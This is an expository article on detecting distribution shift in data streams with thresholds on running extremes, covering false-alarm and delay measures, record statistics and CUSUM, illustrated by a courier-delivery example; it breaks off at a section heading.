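# Detecting distribution shift in data streams with thresholds on running extremes

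## Streams, running extremes, false alarms and delay

Change detection is the statistical problem of noticing, while data are still coming in, that the process producing them has changed. The observations arrive in a stream, one after another, and a program has to judge each one without waiting for the rest. A change in the probability distribution that produces the data is a distribution shift, and the time at which it happens is the change point. The problem comes from factory quality control. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to Shewhart, who proposed raising an alarm as soon as a measurement fell outside preset limits, and to Page, whose 1954 procedure added up evidence over many measurements.

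A machine-learning model in use raises the same problem, because it was fitted to past data and future data may differ. A monitor therefore runs alongside the model and reduces each observation to a single number, the score. The score may be the model's error, its loss, or a novelty score, which measures how unlike the training data an input is. Many monitors compare the current score with the most extreme score so far, either the highest (the running maximum) or the lowest (the running minimum). They react when the current score differs from that running extreme by a set margin. With a smaller margin, the monitor detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms.

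### Ten deliveries

Suppose a courier firm uses a model to predict how long each delivery will take. The score is the size of the model's error in minutes. A bridge closes just before the seventh delivery, so the change point is 7, the first observation from the new distribution. (Some authors, including those of *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a retrospective on the statistician Gary Lorden, use the last observation from the old distribution instead, which moves every formula by one.)

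| Delivery | Score | Running maximum | Running minimum | Rise above running minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 5 |

The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds its running minimum by at least the margin. With a margin of 4, it raises an alarm at delivery 5, which is a false alarm because the bridge has not yet closed and there is no change to detect. A margin of 5 gives an alarm at delivery 8, one delivery after the change point, and a margin of 6 gives one at delivery 9. A margin of 7 gives no alarm during the ten deliveries. Some monitors use two margins, a smaller warning level that prompts preparation and a larger alarm level that declares a change. With levels of 4 and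 6, the firm would get a warning at delivery 5 and an alarm at delivery 9.

For a quantity that should stay high, such as accuracy, the monitor instead measures the fall from the running maximum. Another option is to wait for a score that exceeds the previous running maximum by the margin. With a margin of 1, this monitor would raise an alarm at delivery 2, when the maximum was based on only one score. The monitored quantity can be the raw score, an error rate over all observations so far, or the CUSUM statistic, which is a running total of evidence for a change, measured from its own lowest point. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, describe the general method as computing a statistic from the data so far and stopping the first time it exceeds a threshold. The height of the threshold balances false alarms against delay.

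### What can shift

A model maps inputs X to labels Y, and the joint distribution of the two can change in several ways. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how well neural architectures withstand change over time, distinguishes covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the relation between input and label, stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. In a label shift, the label frequencies P(Y) change. That paper's stricter definition also requires the distribution of inputs for each label to stay fixed. In a concept drift, P(Y | X) itself changes, as when the bridge closure makes the same address at the same hour take longer to reach. *A Framework for Evaluating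 and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution.

The categories overlap. Suppose 80% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail contains a link, and the share of spam rises from 10% to 40%. Spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before, so this is a pure label shift. But the share of messages with a link rises from 26% to 44%, so the distribution of inputs has changed, and the chance that a message with a link is spam rises from 31% to 73%, so the relation between input and label has changed too.

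The score determines which of these changes a monitor can find. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, proves that for independent observations, if the score has the same distribution before and after the change, any test based on the scores alone detects the change no more often than it raises a false alarm. A novelty score computed from addresses and hours would miss the bridge closure for as long as customers kept ordering as before. The prediction error would reflect the closure, but only after the parcel had arrived and the firm knew the true time.

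Shifts also differ in speed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* records the positions where each shift starts and ends. The difference between them is the shift's width, which is zero for a sudden shift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes two forms of wider shift. In a gradual shift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, with more and more observations coming from the new one, as when a firm replaces its vans one by one. In an incremental shift, the distribution passes through intermediate stages, as when the whole fleet ages and slows. Neighbouring stages may be indistinguishable, so a monitor that compared each score only with recent ones could miss the entire shift. A running minimum does not rise with the scores, so a slow rise adds up until it reaches the margin. Delay needs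 careful interpretation for wide shifts, because a monitor can react before the change is complete. A monitor that takes 200 observations to react to a shift of width 1,000 has reacted when the change was a fifth complete.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* excludes one-off deviations, whether outliers or noise, from its definition of drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) distinguishes an outlier, which is one example that is anomalous under the current distribution, from a "blip", which is a short run of examples from a different distribution. Its example of a blip is Cyber Monday, a single day of large discounts at online shops. Whether a monitor should react to a blip is disputed, since a model that adapts to Cyber Monday has to change back the next day.

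Outliers are particularly damaging to a running extreme because a single one can change it permanently. If the 3 at delivery 4 were a lucky 0 instead, the running minimum would drop to 0 and stay there, and a monitor with a margin of 5, which had been right before, would raise a false alarm at delivery 5. If delivery 3 had a freak error of 15, a monitor that waits for new records would then stay silent, because no error in the remaining seven deliveries comes near 15.

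### Three ways to count false alarms

Write T for the number of the observation at which the first alarm comes, with T = ∞ if none ever does. The decision to stop at observation n may use only the first n observations, and statisticians call a T with this property a stopping time. Write P∞ and E∞ for probability and expectation when no change ever happens. Three measures of false alarms are in common use:

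- The average run length, ARL = E∞[T], is the expected number of observations before the first alarm when nothing changes.
- The probability of false alarm, PFA = P∞(T < ∞), is the chance that an alarm is ever raised when nothing changes, however long the stream runs.
- The fixed-horizon probability, P∞(T ≤ m), is the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations.

The ARL and the PFA exclude each other, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out. Suppose the PFA is 0.05. Then on 95% of unchanged streams T is infinite. Cut every run off at some number H and the average of the shortened runs is still at least 0.95 × H; since H can be as large as one likes, the ARL is infinite. Conversely, a finite ARL means that T is finite with probability one, so a false alarm comes sooner or later and the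 PFA equals one. (An infinite ARL does not guarantee a PFA below one. If the chance of silence through n observations is 1/n, an alarm is certain in the end, but the ARL is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite sum.)

To keep its PFA below one, a monitor must keep getting stricter. One way is to run an independent test at each observation n with false-alarm probability 0.05/(n(n + 1)). These probabilities start at 0.025 and 0.0083 and add up to 0.05 over an endless stream. At observation 1,000 the probability is about one in twenty million, so a late change must be very large to be detected. The usual alternative, which Song uses as an example, keeps the probability at 1/γ for every observation. The wait for the first false alarm then follows a geometric distribution with mean γ, so the ARL is γ and the PFA is one.

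A monitor can have a large ARL and still raise many early alarms, because the ARL is an average. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm at observation 10 on half of all unchanged streams and at observation 19,990 on the other half has an ARL of 10,000. A monitor with a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of an alarm at each observation has the same ARL.

| Monitor | ARL | PFA | Alarm within 10 | Alarm within 1,000 |
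|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance, 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Observation 10 or 19,990, equally likely | 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance 0.05/(n(n + 1)) at observation n | infinite | 4.9% | 4.5% | 4.9% |

An operator who knew only the ARL could not tell the first two monitors apart. The third has an infinite ARL but still raises more alarms in its first ten observations than the constant-chance monitor does, because it uses nearly all its allowance at the start. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas build conformal monitors, which need no knowledge of the distribution. To limit early alarms, they also guarantee that the chance of a false alarm by observation m is at most m/γ, where γ is the guaranteed ARL. For m = 10 and γ = 10,000 that limit is 0.1%, and the two-point monitor's chance of a false alarm is 500 times as high.

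How well the average run length (ARL) describes false alarms depends on the distribution of the time to the first one. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* proves that for several standard detectors this distribution becomes approximately exponential as the threshold rises, and concludes that the ARL then describes the false alarms completely. Under an exponential distribution, the chance of an alarm within m observations is about 1 − exp(−m/ARL), so about 63% of first false alarms occur within the ARL. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022) caution in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* that the ARL is a suitable criterion only when the distribution is close to geometric, the discrete counterpart of the exponential.

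Monitors that compare raw scores with a running extreme do not necessarily meet this condition. A running minimum can only fall, so a threshold set at the minimum plus a margin can only fall too. If the scores are independent, the chance of a false alarm at the next observation therefore never goes down. When a monitor raises an alarm at each new maximum, its threshold can only rise, so most of its false alarms come early. In both cases, the fixed-horizon probability provides information that the ARL does not.

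*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) monitored patients after a heart attack. At one threshold the ARL was about 180 measurements, which converts to a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60. At a higher threshold the ARL was about 1,203 and the chance was 5%. Among patients who survived, however, 39% had an alarm within 60 measurements at the lower threshold and 23% at the higher one. The paper concludes that survivors' potassium levels also change, but less. That may be true, but a poor statistical model of a stable patient would produce the same excess of alarms, and the number of alarms can't show which explanation is right.

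Limiting the chance of a false alarm within a fixed horizon is a stronger requirement than setting a minimum ARL. Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre (2019), in *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection*, show that if the chance of a false alarm within N observations is at most α, the ARL is at least N(1 − α). For a 30-day month of one-minute checks, N is 43,200, so a 5% limit guarantees an ARL of at least 41,040. But an ARL of 41,040 does not guarantee the 5% limit. A monitor with that ARL and the same chance of a false alarm at every check has a 65% chance of a false alarm within the month. It would need an ARL of about 842,000 to reduce that chance to 5%.

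Limiting the chance of a false alarm in the first N observations doesn't limit it in later ones. Sokolov and colleagues therefore prefer to require that, at any point in the stream, the chance of a false alarm within the next m observations, given none so far, is at most α. The two-point monitor fails this requirement because, if it has raised no alarm by observation 19,989, it is certain to raise one at the next. They prove that the requirement guarantees an ARL of at least 1 + m(1/α − 1). For example, with one observation per minute, a 1% limit over any 1,440 observations (one day) guarantees an ARL of at least 142,561.

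Dependence between observations weakens these guarantees. If each check has a false-alarm chance of at most α, the chance of a false alarm within m checks is at most mα, whatever the dependence. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) uses this to derive a lower bound on the ARL, which is 500.5 for α = 0.001. Independent checks with a false-alarm chance of exactly 0.001 would have an ARL of 1,000, so an engineer who assumes independence may promise about twice the ARL that the per-check rate guarantees.

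### Delay, on average and at worst

The detection delay is the number of observations from the change point ν to the alarm at T, or T − ν when T ≥ ν. Its average, E_ν[T − ν | T ≥ ν], excludes streams where a false alarm came first, and it depends on ν. Pollak's 1985 measure of delay is the largest of these averages over all possible change points. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, where the mean of a noisy signal rose by half a standard deviation, all four detectors were slowest on average when the change came at the first observation, because their statistics then started far from the threshold. A running minimum has a further problem with a change this early, because there are no earlier observations from which to establish a normal low.

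Lorden's measure, from 1971, is harsher. For a change at ν, look at everything that could have happened before it and choose the history that leaves the monitor slowest to react. Average the delay over what happens after the change, with that history held fixed. Then take the largest result over all ν. In symbols, with the convention that an alarm at the change point itself counts as a delay of one, this is

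sup_ν ess sup E_ν[(T − ν + 1)⁺ | X₁, …, X_{ν−1}],

where "ess sup" stands for the worst history, leaving aside histories of probability zero, and the plus sign sets negative delays to zero. The delivery example shows what a history can do. Had the fourth score been 4 instead of 3, the running minimum would have stayed at 4, and the monitor with a margin of 5 would have gone off at delivery 9 instead of delivery 8, although everything after the bridge closure was the same.

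The pessimism of Lorden's measure is not always warranted. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) recommends Lorden's measure when whatever causes the change takes the observations into account, and Pollak's when the cause acts independently of them. Lorden's measure therefore suits a spammer who can follow the filter's scores and strikes when the monitor is furthest from an alarm, while Pollak's suits a bridge closure.

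Neither figure is informative without the false-alarm rate, since a monitor that raises an alarm at every observation has a delay of zero. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds a fixed limit, where the scores follow a standard normal distribution until a shift raises their mean by one standard deviation. A limit of 2.33 gives an ARL of 100 and an average delay of about 10 observations. Raising the limit to 3.09 increases the ARL to 1,000 and the average delay to about 54 observations for the same shift.

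Reducing false alarms need not lengthen the delay so much. Halme and Koivunen cite a lower bound due to Lai: for large ARLs, no monitor can have a worst average delay much below log(ARL)/I, where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the old and new distributions are. For a shift of one standard deviation, I is 0.5, and the bound's leading term rises from 9.2 observations at an ARL of 100 to only 13.8 at 1,000. The fixed limit's delay is so far above this bound because the limit is applied to each score separately, without using earlier scores. Wang and Xie express the trade-off between delay and false alarms as minimising λ × delay − ARL, where λ is the number of observations of run length one would give up to detect a change one observation sooner.

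### From run length to alarms per year

An ARL is measured in observations, so people who answer alarms have to convert it to days or years. If the monitor starts afresh after each false alarm, the ARL is also the average number of observations between consecutive false alarms, which is how *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2022) describes it. A monitor that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year, so its long-run average number of false alarms per year is 525,600 divided by the ARL.

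| ARL of each monitor | False alarms a year, one monitor | False alarms a year, 100 monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 526 | 52,560 |
| 10,000 | 53 | 5,256 |
| 100,000 | 5.3 | 526 |
| 525,600 | 1 | 100 |
| 52,560,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

At one check a minute, an ARL of 10,000 means about one false alarm a week, so a hundred such monitors produce more than fourteen a day. An ARL of 525,600 means one false alarm a year on average, but if the chance per check is constant, the monitor has only a 37% chance of a year without any. To raise that chance to 95%, a single monitor needs an ARL of about 10.2 million. For 100 independent monitors to have a 95% chance of a year with no false alarms among them, each needs an ARL of about a billion.

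With many monitors, "average run length" (ARL) becomes ambiguous. *A Two-stage Online Monitoring Procedure for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (2017) uses it for the average number of observations until the first false alarm in any stream. For 100 independent monitors checked once a minute, each with an ARL of 10,000 and a constant chance of a false alarm per check, that is about 100 minutes. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) generalises this to the expected time until at least η streams have raised false alarms, which is roughly 510 minutes in the same example for η = 5.

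The yearly totals in the table hold whether or not the monitors are independent, because expected counts add. Independence does affect the average time to the first false alarm. With 100 independent monitors it is 100 minutes, but if all 100 read the same faulty clock and go off together, it is 10,000 minutes, and 100 alarms then arrive at once.

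## Alarms when an observation passes the previous maximum

The simplest running-maximum monitor raises an alarm when a single score exceeds the previous maximum by more than a margin δ. With δ = 0, every new maximum raises an alarm. Statisticians call a new maximum a record, and they can calculate how often records occur in an unchanged stream even if they don't know the distribution of the scores.

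### Records in an unchanged stream

If the scores are exchangeable (their joint distribution is the same in any order) and ties have probability zero, the highest of the first n scores is equally likely to be at any of the n positions, so observation n is a record with probability 1/n. Independent scores from one continuous distribution meet both conditions. The expected number of records among n observations is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58 for large n. In *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, Glick (1978) gives 7.49 for 1,000 observations and 14.39 for a million, and notes that even mathematicians and statisticians guess numbers that are far too high. The first observation is a record only by convention, so excluding it leaves 6.49 expected false alarms in 1,000 observations.

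Glick compared the rule with 65 years of rainfall in Vancouver. For each calendar month, he counted record highs and record lows, reading the years both forwards and backwards, which gave 48 sequences. The rule predicts an average of 4.76 records per sequence, and he found 4.77.

By the same reasoning, after n observations, the next m contain no record with probability n/(n + m), because the highest of all n + m must be among the first n. The probability of no alarm from the second observation through the nth is therefore 1/n. The monitor in the earlier example, which had an infinite average run length (ARL) but was certain to raise a false alarm eventually, had this same probability of no alarm. Half of all unchanged streams have an alarm at the second observation, and half of the 6.49 false alarms expected in 1,000 observations come by observation 39. Ignoring records among the first 100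 observations reduces the expected number of false alarms by observation 1,000 to 2.30, but the probability of at least one is still 90%.

Real scores often violate the assumptions. If each score equals the previous one plus an independent random step, the stream is a random walk and sets far more records. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) gives the expected number as about √(4n/π), or 36 in 1,000 observations, even though the distribution of the steps never changes. Smoothing also adds records. For averages of neighbouring pairs of scores, *Records for the moving average of a time series* (2019) finds that the chance of a record approaches 1.5/n when extreme scores are common enough, and returns slowly to 1/n when they are rarer. Rounding removes records by turning some into ties. *Rounding Effects in Record Statistics* (Wergen, Volovik and colleagues, 2012) examined 50 years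 of daily temperatures from 361 American weather stations, reported in whole degrees Fahrenheit. Only 75% of the highs that equalled or beat the previous maximum actually beat it.

### Margins above and below the maximum

Gouet, López and Sanz (2007), in *Asymptotic normality for the counting process of weak records and δ-records*, call an observation a δ-record if it exceeds the previous maximum plus δ. In the delivery example, the records after the first score came at deliveries 2, 5, 8 and 9. With δ = 1, only the false alarm at delivery 2 remains. The other three records each beat the previous maximum by exactly one minute, so the margin removes them, including both alarms that followed the change.

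*On the number and sum of near-record observations* (Balakrishnan, Pakes and Stepanov, 2005) studies near-records, which are observations that do not pass the maximum but lie less than a distance a below it. With a = 2, the near-records in the delivery example are deliveries 3, 7 and 10. A monitor can issue a warning at a near-record and an alarm when an observation passes the maximum, or the maximum plus a margin. The firm would have had a warning at delivery 7, the first after the closure, and an alarm at delivery 8. It would also have had a false warning at delivery 3.

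A score above the lower edge of the band is a δ-record with δ = −a, so one formula covers both warnings and alarms. But Gouet, López and Sanz point out that the chance of a δ-record depends on the distribution of the scores whenever δ is not zero, so any calculation with a margin needs an assumption about that distribution.

### False alarms for Gumbel scores

The Gumbel distribution makes the calculation short. Its distribution function, the probability that a score is at most x, is F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)). It has a standard deviation of about 1.28, and far above its centre the chance of exceeding x falls by a factor of e for each further unit. Lowering x by δ raises F to a power: F(x − δ) = F(x)^(e^δ). Observation n is a δ-record if all n − 1 earlier scores lie below its value minus δ. Given that its value is x, this has probability F(x)^((n−1)e^δ). Since F(x) is itself uniformly distributed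 between 0 and 1, averaging over x gives

1/((n − 1)e^δ + 1).

*Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model* (Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues, 2020) derives this formula and extends it to streams with a steady trend. For δ = 0 the formula reduces to 1/n. At observation 1,000, a margin of 2 lowers the chance of a false alarm from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7,400. Over observations 2 to 1,000, it lowers the expected number of false alarms from 6.49 to 0.99. More than a third of the remaining 0.99 are expected in the first ten observations.

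### A trend and a jump

After a change, the earlier scores come from a lower distribution than the newest one. For Gumbel scores, an earlier score whose distribution is s units lower reduces the chance of an alarm as much as e^(−s) scores from the current distribution would. If K is the sum of these weights over all earlier scores, the chance of an alarm is 1/(K·e^δ + 1). Without a change, K is n − 1.

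Suppose the scores rise by c per observation. The latest earlier score then counts as e^(−c), the one before it as e^(−2c), and so on, so K settles at 1/(e^c − 1), which is 9.5 for c = 0.1. At that value of c, the long-run chance of an alarm per observation is 0.095 with no margin (one alarm every 10.5 observations) and 0.014 with a margin of 2 (one every 71).

Suppose instead that the scores jump by Δ after n observations with no shift, and stay at the new level. Each old score then counts as e^(−Δ) of a new one, so K starts at n·e^(−Δ) and grows by one with every further observation. A jump of 3 after 1,000 observations reduces K to about 50. The monitor is then as likely to raise an alarm as it was near the 50th observation of the unchanged stream.

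| Margin δ | Expected alarms, observations 2–1,000, no change | Expected alarms, observations 1,001–1,100, no change | The same 100 observations after a jump of 3 | Long-run alarms per 100 observations, trend of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (warning level) | 35.8 | 0.70 | 7.5 | 44 |
| 0 | 6.49 | 0.095 | 1.09 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 2.58 | 0.035 | 0.41 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.013 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.0047 | 0.055 | 0.52 |

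Raising the margin from 0 to 2 reduces false alarms, alarms after the jump and alarms under the trend each by a factor of about 7, because the margin multiplies K by e^δ whether or not a change has happened. At each margin from 0 to 3, the 100 observations after the jump produce between 11 and 12 times as many alarms as 100 unchanged ones. For these scores, a larger margin therefore reduces the number of alarms without making an alarm better evidence of a change.

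Gouet and colleagues show that, for Gumbel scores under a trend, a δ-record with a positive margin makes another less likely at the next observation. Waiting for a second alarm is therefore a poor way to confirm the first. By their formula, with a trend of 0.1 and a margin of 2, an alarm lowers the chance of another at the next observation from 1.4% to 0.2%. The chance falls because the score that raised the alarm is also the new maximum, and the next score has to beat it by the full margin.

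### Waiting for the first alarm

The wait after a jump depends on whether the maximum keeps moving. Consider first a monitor that fixes the maximum after n quiet observations and never updates it. For Gumbel scores, the chance that it stays silent for k observations after a jump of Δ is

n/(n + k·e^(Δ−δ)).

With no jump and no margin, this reduces to Glick's n/(n + m). The chance falls to one half at the median wait, k = n·e^(δ−Δ). For a jump of 3 after 1,000 quiet observations, the median is about 50 observations with no margin and 368 with a margin of 2. If the same jump comes after 10,000 quiet observations, the medians are 498 and 3,679. Later changes take longer to find because a longer quiet period leaves a higher maximum. With a warning level at δ = −2, the median wait is only 7 observations when the jump comes at 1,000, but an unchanged stream would also give a false warning after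 a median of about 135.

*Beyond the record* (2026), which tests weather forecasts by AI models, uses a fixed maximum of this kind, the highest temperature for each place and calendar month between 1979 and 2021. It measures how far a later observation exceeds that maximum in units of local variability. This margin matters to the forecasts' users because, as *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports, models trained on past weather underestimated record-breaking events, and their errors grew with the margin.

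A running maximum, by contrast, keeps rising after the change. A score that exceeds the old maximum by less than the margin triggers no alarm but raises the threshold for every later score. In the example with a jump of 3 and a margin of 2, the expected number of alarms in the first 368 observations after the jump is 0.29, so the chance of an alarm by then is at most 29%, compared with 50% for a fixed maximum. A numerical solution for the running maximum gives a median wait of about 3,100 observations, more than eight times as long as for the fixed one. Without a margin, the two monitors have the same wait, because the first score above the old maximum triggers the alarm in both.

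### How the tail of the distribution changes the result

For Gumbel scores, the margin affects true and false alarms similarly because of the shape of the upper tail, which is how the probability of very high scores falls off. The normal distribution has a lighter tail, in which each further unit reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. A heavy tail falls off more slowly than an exponential one. An extreme example is the Pareto distribution with F(x) = 1 − 1/x for x above 1, where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x and the mean is infinite.

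The following table gives the chance that the next observation raises an alarm after 1,000 quiet ones, when the maximum is at its median. The margin and the jump are in standard deviations for the normal scores and in the units of the formulas above for the other two.

| Scores | No change, δ = 0 | No change, δ = 2 | Jump of 3, δ = 0 | Jump of 3, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 1,443 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2.4 | 1 in 71 |
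| Gumbel | 1 in 1,443 | 1 in 10,700 | 1 in 72 | 1 in 531 |
| Pareto | 1 in 1,443 | 1 in 1,445 | 1 in 1,440 | 1 in 1,442 |

For normal scores, the margin makes a false alarm nearly 7,000 times less likely but a true alarm only 30 times less likely, so an alarm with a margin is much stronger evidence of a change. With a fixed maximum, the monitor would detect the jump within about 50 observations half the time. But if the maximum keeps updating, it soon adapts to the new level, and the expected number of alarms after the jump is only 0.06, however long the stream runs. The monitor therefore has at least a 94% chance of never detecting the jump.

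False alarms can run out in the same way. Gouet and colleagues prove that, for independent scores without a trend and a positive margin, the total number of δ-records in an endless stream is finite exactly when the integral

∫₀^∞ f(x)(1 − F(x + δ))/(1 − F(x))² dx

is finite, where f is the density of the scores. It is finite for normal scores and infinite for Gumbel scores. For normal scores with a margin of two standard deviations, the expected number of false alarms in an endless stream is 0.14, of which 0.08 comes at the second observation alone. The probability of false alarm (PFA) is therefore at most 14%. For exponential scores, in Wergen's summary, the number of δ-records keeps growing as e^(−δ)·ln n, so a margin reduces the false alarms by a constant factor but never ends them.

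With a heavy tail, the number grows as ln n whatever the margin. Records of such scores lie further and further apart, and a fixed margin eventually becomes negligible beside the gaps between them. In the Pareto row of the table the maximum is about 1,443, so a margin of 2 changes almost nothing, but a jump of 3 is just as hard to notice. Even a steady trend may not help. Gouet and colleagues prove that when the upper tail has an infinite mean, the long-run alarm rate is zero for every trend and every margin. (A margin can still have a lasting effect in some of these cases. For one family of heavy-tailed distributions with a trend, their formulas include a case where the chance of an alarm with a margin settles at 64% of the chance without one, while both shrink towards zero.)

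A margin proportional to the maximum works better for heavy tails. Wergen calls a score that exceeds a fixed multiple of the previous maximum a geometric record. For the Pareto scores above, requiring twice the previous maximum halves the long-run chance of a false alarm. This is equivalent to a fixed margin on the logarithm of the score, which has an exponential tail for these scores. The monitor then responds to changes that multiply the scores, such as a doubling of every error, but still barely responds to a change that adds a few units.

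How much warning a fixed band gives also depends on the tail. According to *Near-Record Values in Discrete Random Sequences* (2022), near-records outnumber records when the tail is light but are fewer when it is heavy. In extreme cases, an endless stream contains only finitely many near-records, so a new maximum usually arrives without any earlier score in the band, and the band gives little warning.

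### Foster and Stuart's tests

A test can also use records as evidence without a margin, by counting them over a whole stretch of data instead of reacting to each one. Foster and Stuart proposed two such tests in 1954. As Glick recounts, they had noticed that records were much rarer in Oxford's annual rainfall than in British athletics championships, because athletes had improved over the decades while the rainfall showed no such trend.

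One test uses the number of record highs minus the number of record lows, and the other uses their sum. A rising trend increases the difference by producing more highs and fewer lows, while a growing spread increases the sum by producing more of both. For 100 independent scores from one continuous distribution, not counting the first as a record, the difference has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.9, and the sum has an expected value of 8.4 and a standard deviation of 2.4. Nine highs and one low would give a difference of 8, which is 2.8 standard deviations above the expected value for an unchanged stream. Neither test requires knowing the distribution, and RecordTest's *foster.test* implements both in R.

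*Distribution-free changepoint detection tests based on the breaking of records* (Castillo-Mateo, 2021) extended the idea to estimating when a change happened. Its statistics compare the number of records before and after each possible change point with the number that the 1/n rule predicts. In simulations with 100 normal scores, one of the tests detected a trend of 0.05 standard deviations per observation that began after observation 25 at least 85% of the time. The estimated change point tends to be late because a trend takes time to produce extra records. For the highest temperature of each year in Madrid from 1940 to 2019, the estimated change point was 1990 with the record tests and 1977 with a standard test for a change in level.

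Castillo-Mateo also reports that, in preliminary trials, the tests performed poorly against a sudden shift in the mean. The Gumbel calculation suggests this is because a jump sets only a few records before the maximum catches up with the new level. After that, the record count grows almost as slowly as it would have without the jump, whereas a trend keeps setting records for as long as it lasts.

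## Cumulative evidence measured from its lowest point

A monitor that compares each score with the previous maximum ignores a run of moderately high scores, even though together they may be strong evidence of a change. Page's 1954 procedure, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds up the evidence from all the scores and compares the total with its running minimum.

### The log-likelihood ratio

CUSUM needs a density f₀ for the scores before the change and a density f₁ for the scores after it. The evidence in a score x is its log-likelihood ratio, z = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)). A score with z = 1.5 is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable under the new distribution as under the old one, and a score with negative z is more probable under the old one. If the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and their mean rises from 0 to μ, then z = μ(x − μ/2), so any score above the midpoint μ/2 is evidence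 of a change.

The average of z changes sign at the change point. Before the change, the average of e^z is the integral of f₁, which is 1, and because the exponential function is convex, the average of z itself must be below zero. After the change, the average is

I = ∫ f₁(x) log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) dx.

The average of z after the change, I, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, and it is positive whenever the two differ. In the normal example, z averages −μ²/2 before the change and +μ²/2 after it, so I = μ²/2. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* treats this change in the sign of the average as the property that makes a change detectable.

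### The sum and its running minimum

Let S_n = z₁ + … + z_n, with S₀ = 0. The sum tends to fall before the change and climb after it. Its height above zero is of little use, because a long quiet period may have taken it down to −500. CUSUM therefore measures the sum from its lowest point so far,

W_n = S_n − min(S₀, S₁, …, S_n),

and raises an alarm as soon as W_n reaches a threshold h. This threshold is the margin.

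A program can compute W_n without storing the sum or its minimum. The minimum after n scores is the smaller of the previous minimum and S_n. Subtracting it from S_n therefore gives the larger of two numbers: S_n minus the previous minimum, which is W_{n−1} + z_n, and S_n − S_n, which is 0. Hence

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + z_n), with W₀ = 0.

In this form, CUSUM adds each new piece of evidence to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative.

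To apply this to the ten deliveries, suppose the courier firm's errors have a mean of 5 minutes and a standard deviation of 2, and the firm wants to detect a rise in the mean to 7. Then μ = 1 and z = (x − 6)/2.

| Delivery | Score | z | Sum S | Running minimum of S | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
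| 4 | 3 | −1.5 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4 | −1.0 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.0 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.0 | 0 | −3.5 | 3.5 |

A margin of 1 gives an alarm at delivery 8, a margin of 2 at delivery 9 and a margin of 3 at delivery 10. The 7 at delivery 5, which caused a false alarm in the raw-score monitor with a margin of 4, raises W to only 0.5, and the next score returns it to 0. The table can also be used to estimate when the change happened. W_n is the largest total of evidence over all possible starting points, and the starting point that gives this total comes just after the sum's minimum. Here the minimum occurs at deliveries 6 and 7, so deliveries 7 and 8 tie as the most likely change point. The bridge closed just before delivery 7, so the first of these is correct.

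A lucky 0 at delivery 4 would have permanently lowered the raw running minimum. In CUSUM, it lowers the sum and its minimum by the same amount, so W is still 0 at that delivery and its later values don't change. A freak error of 15 at delivery 3 would do more harm, because it immediately adds 4.5 to W and would trigger a false alarm at any margin up to 4.5. If the margin is higher, the effect fades because ordinary scores lower the sum by 0.5 each on average.

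### Run length grows exponentially and delay linearly

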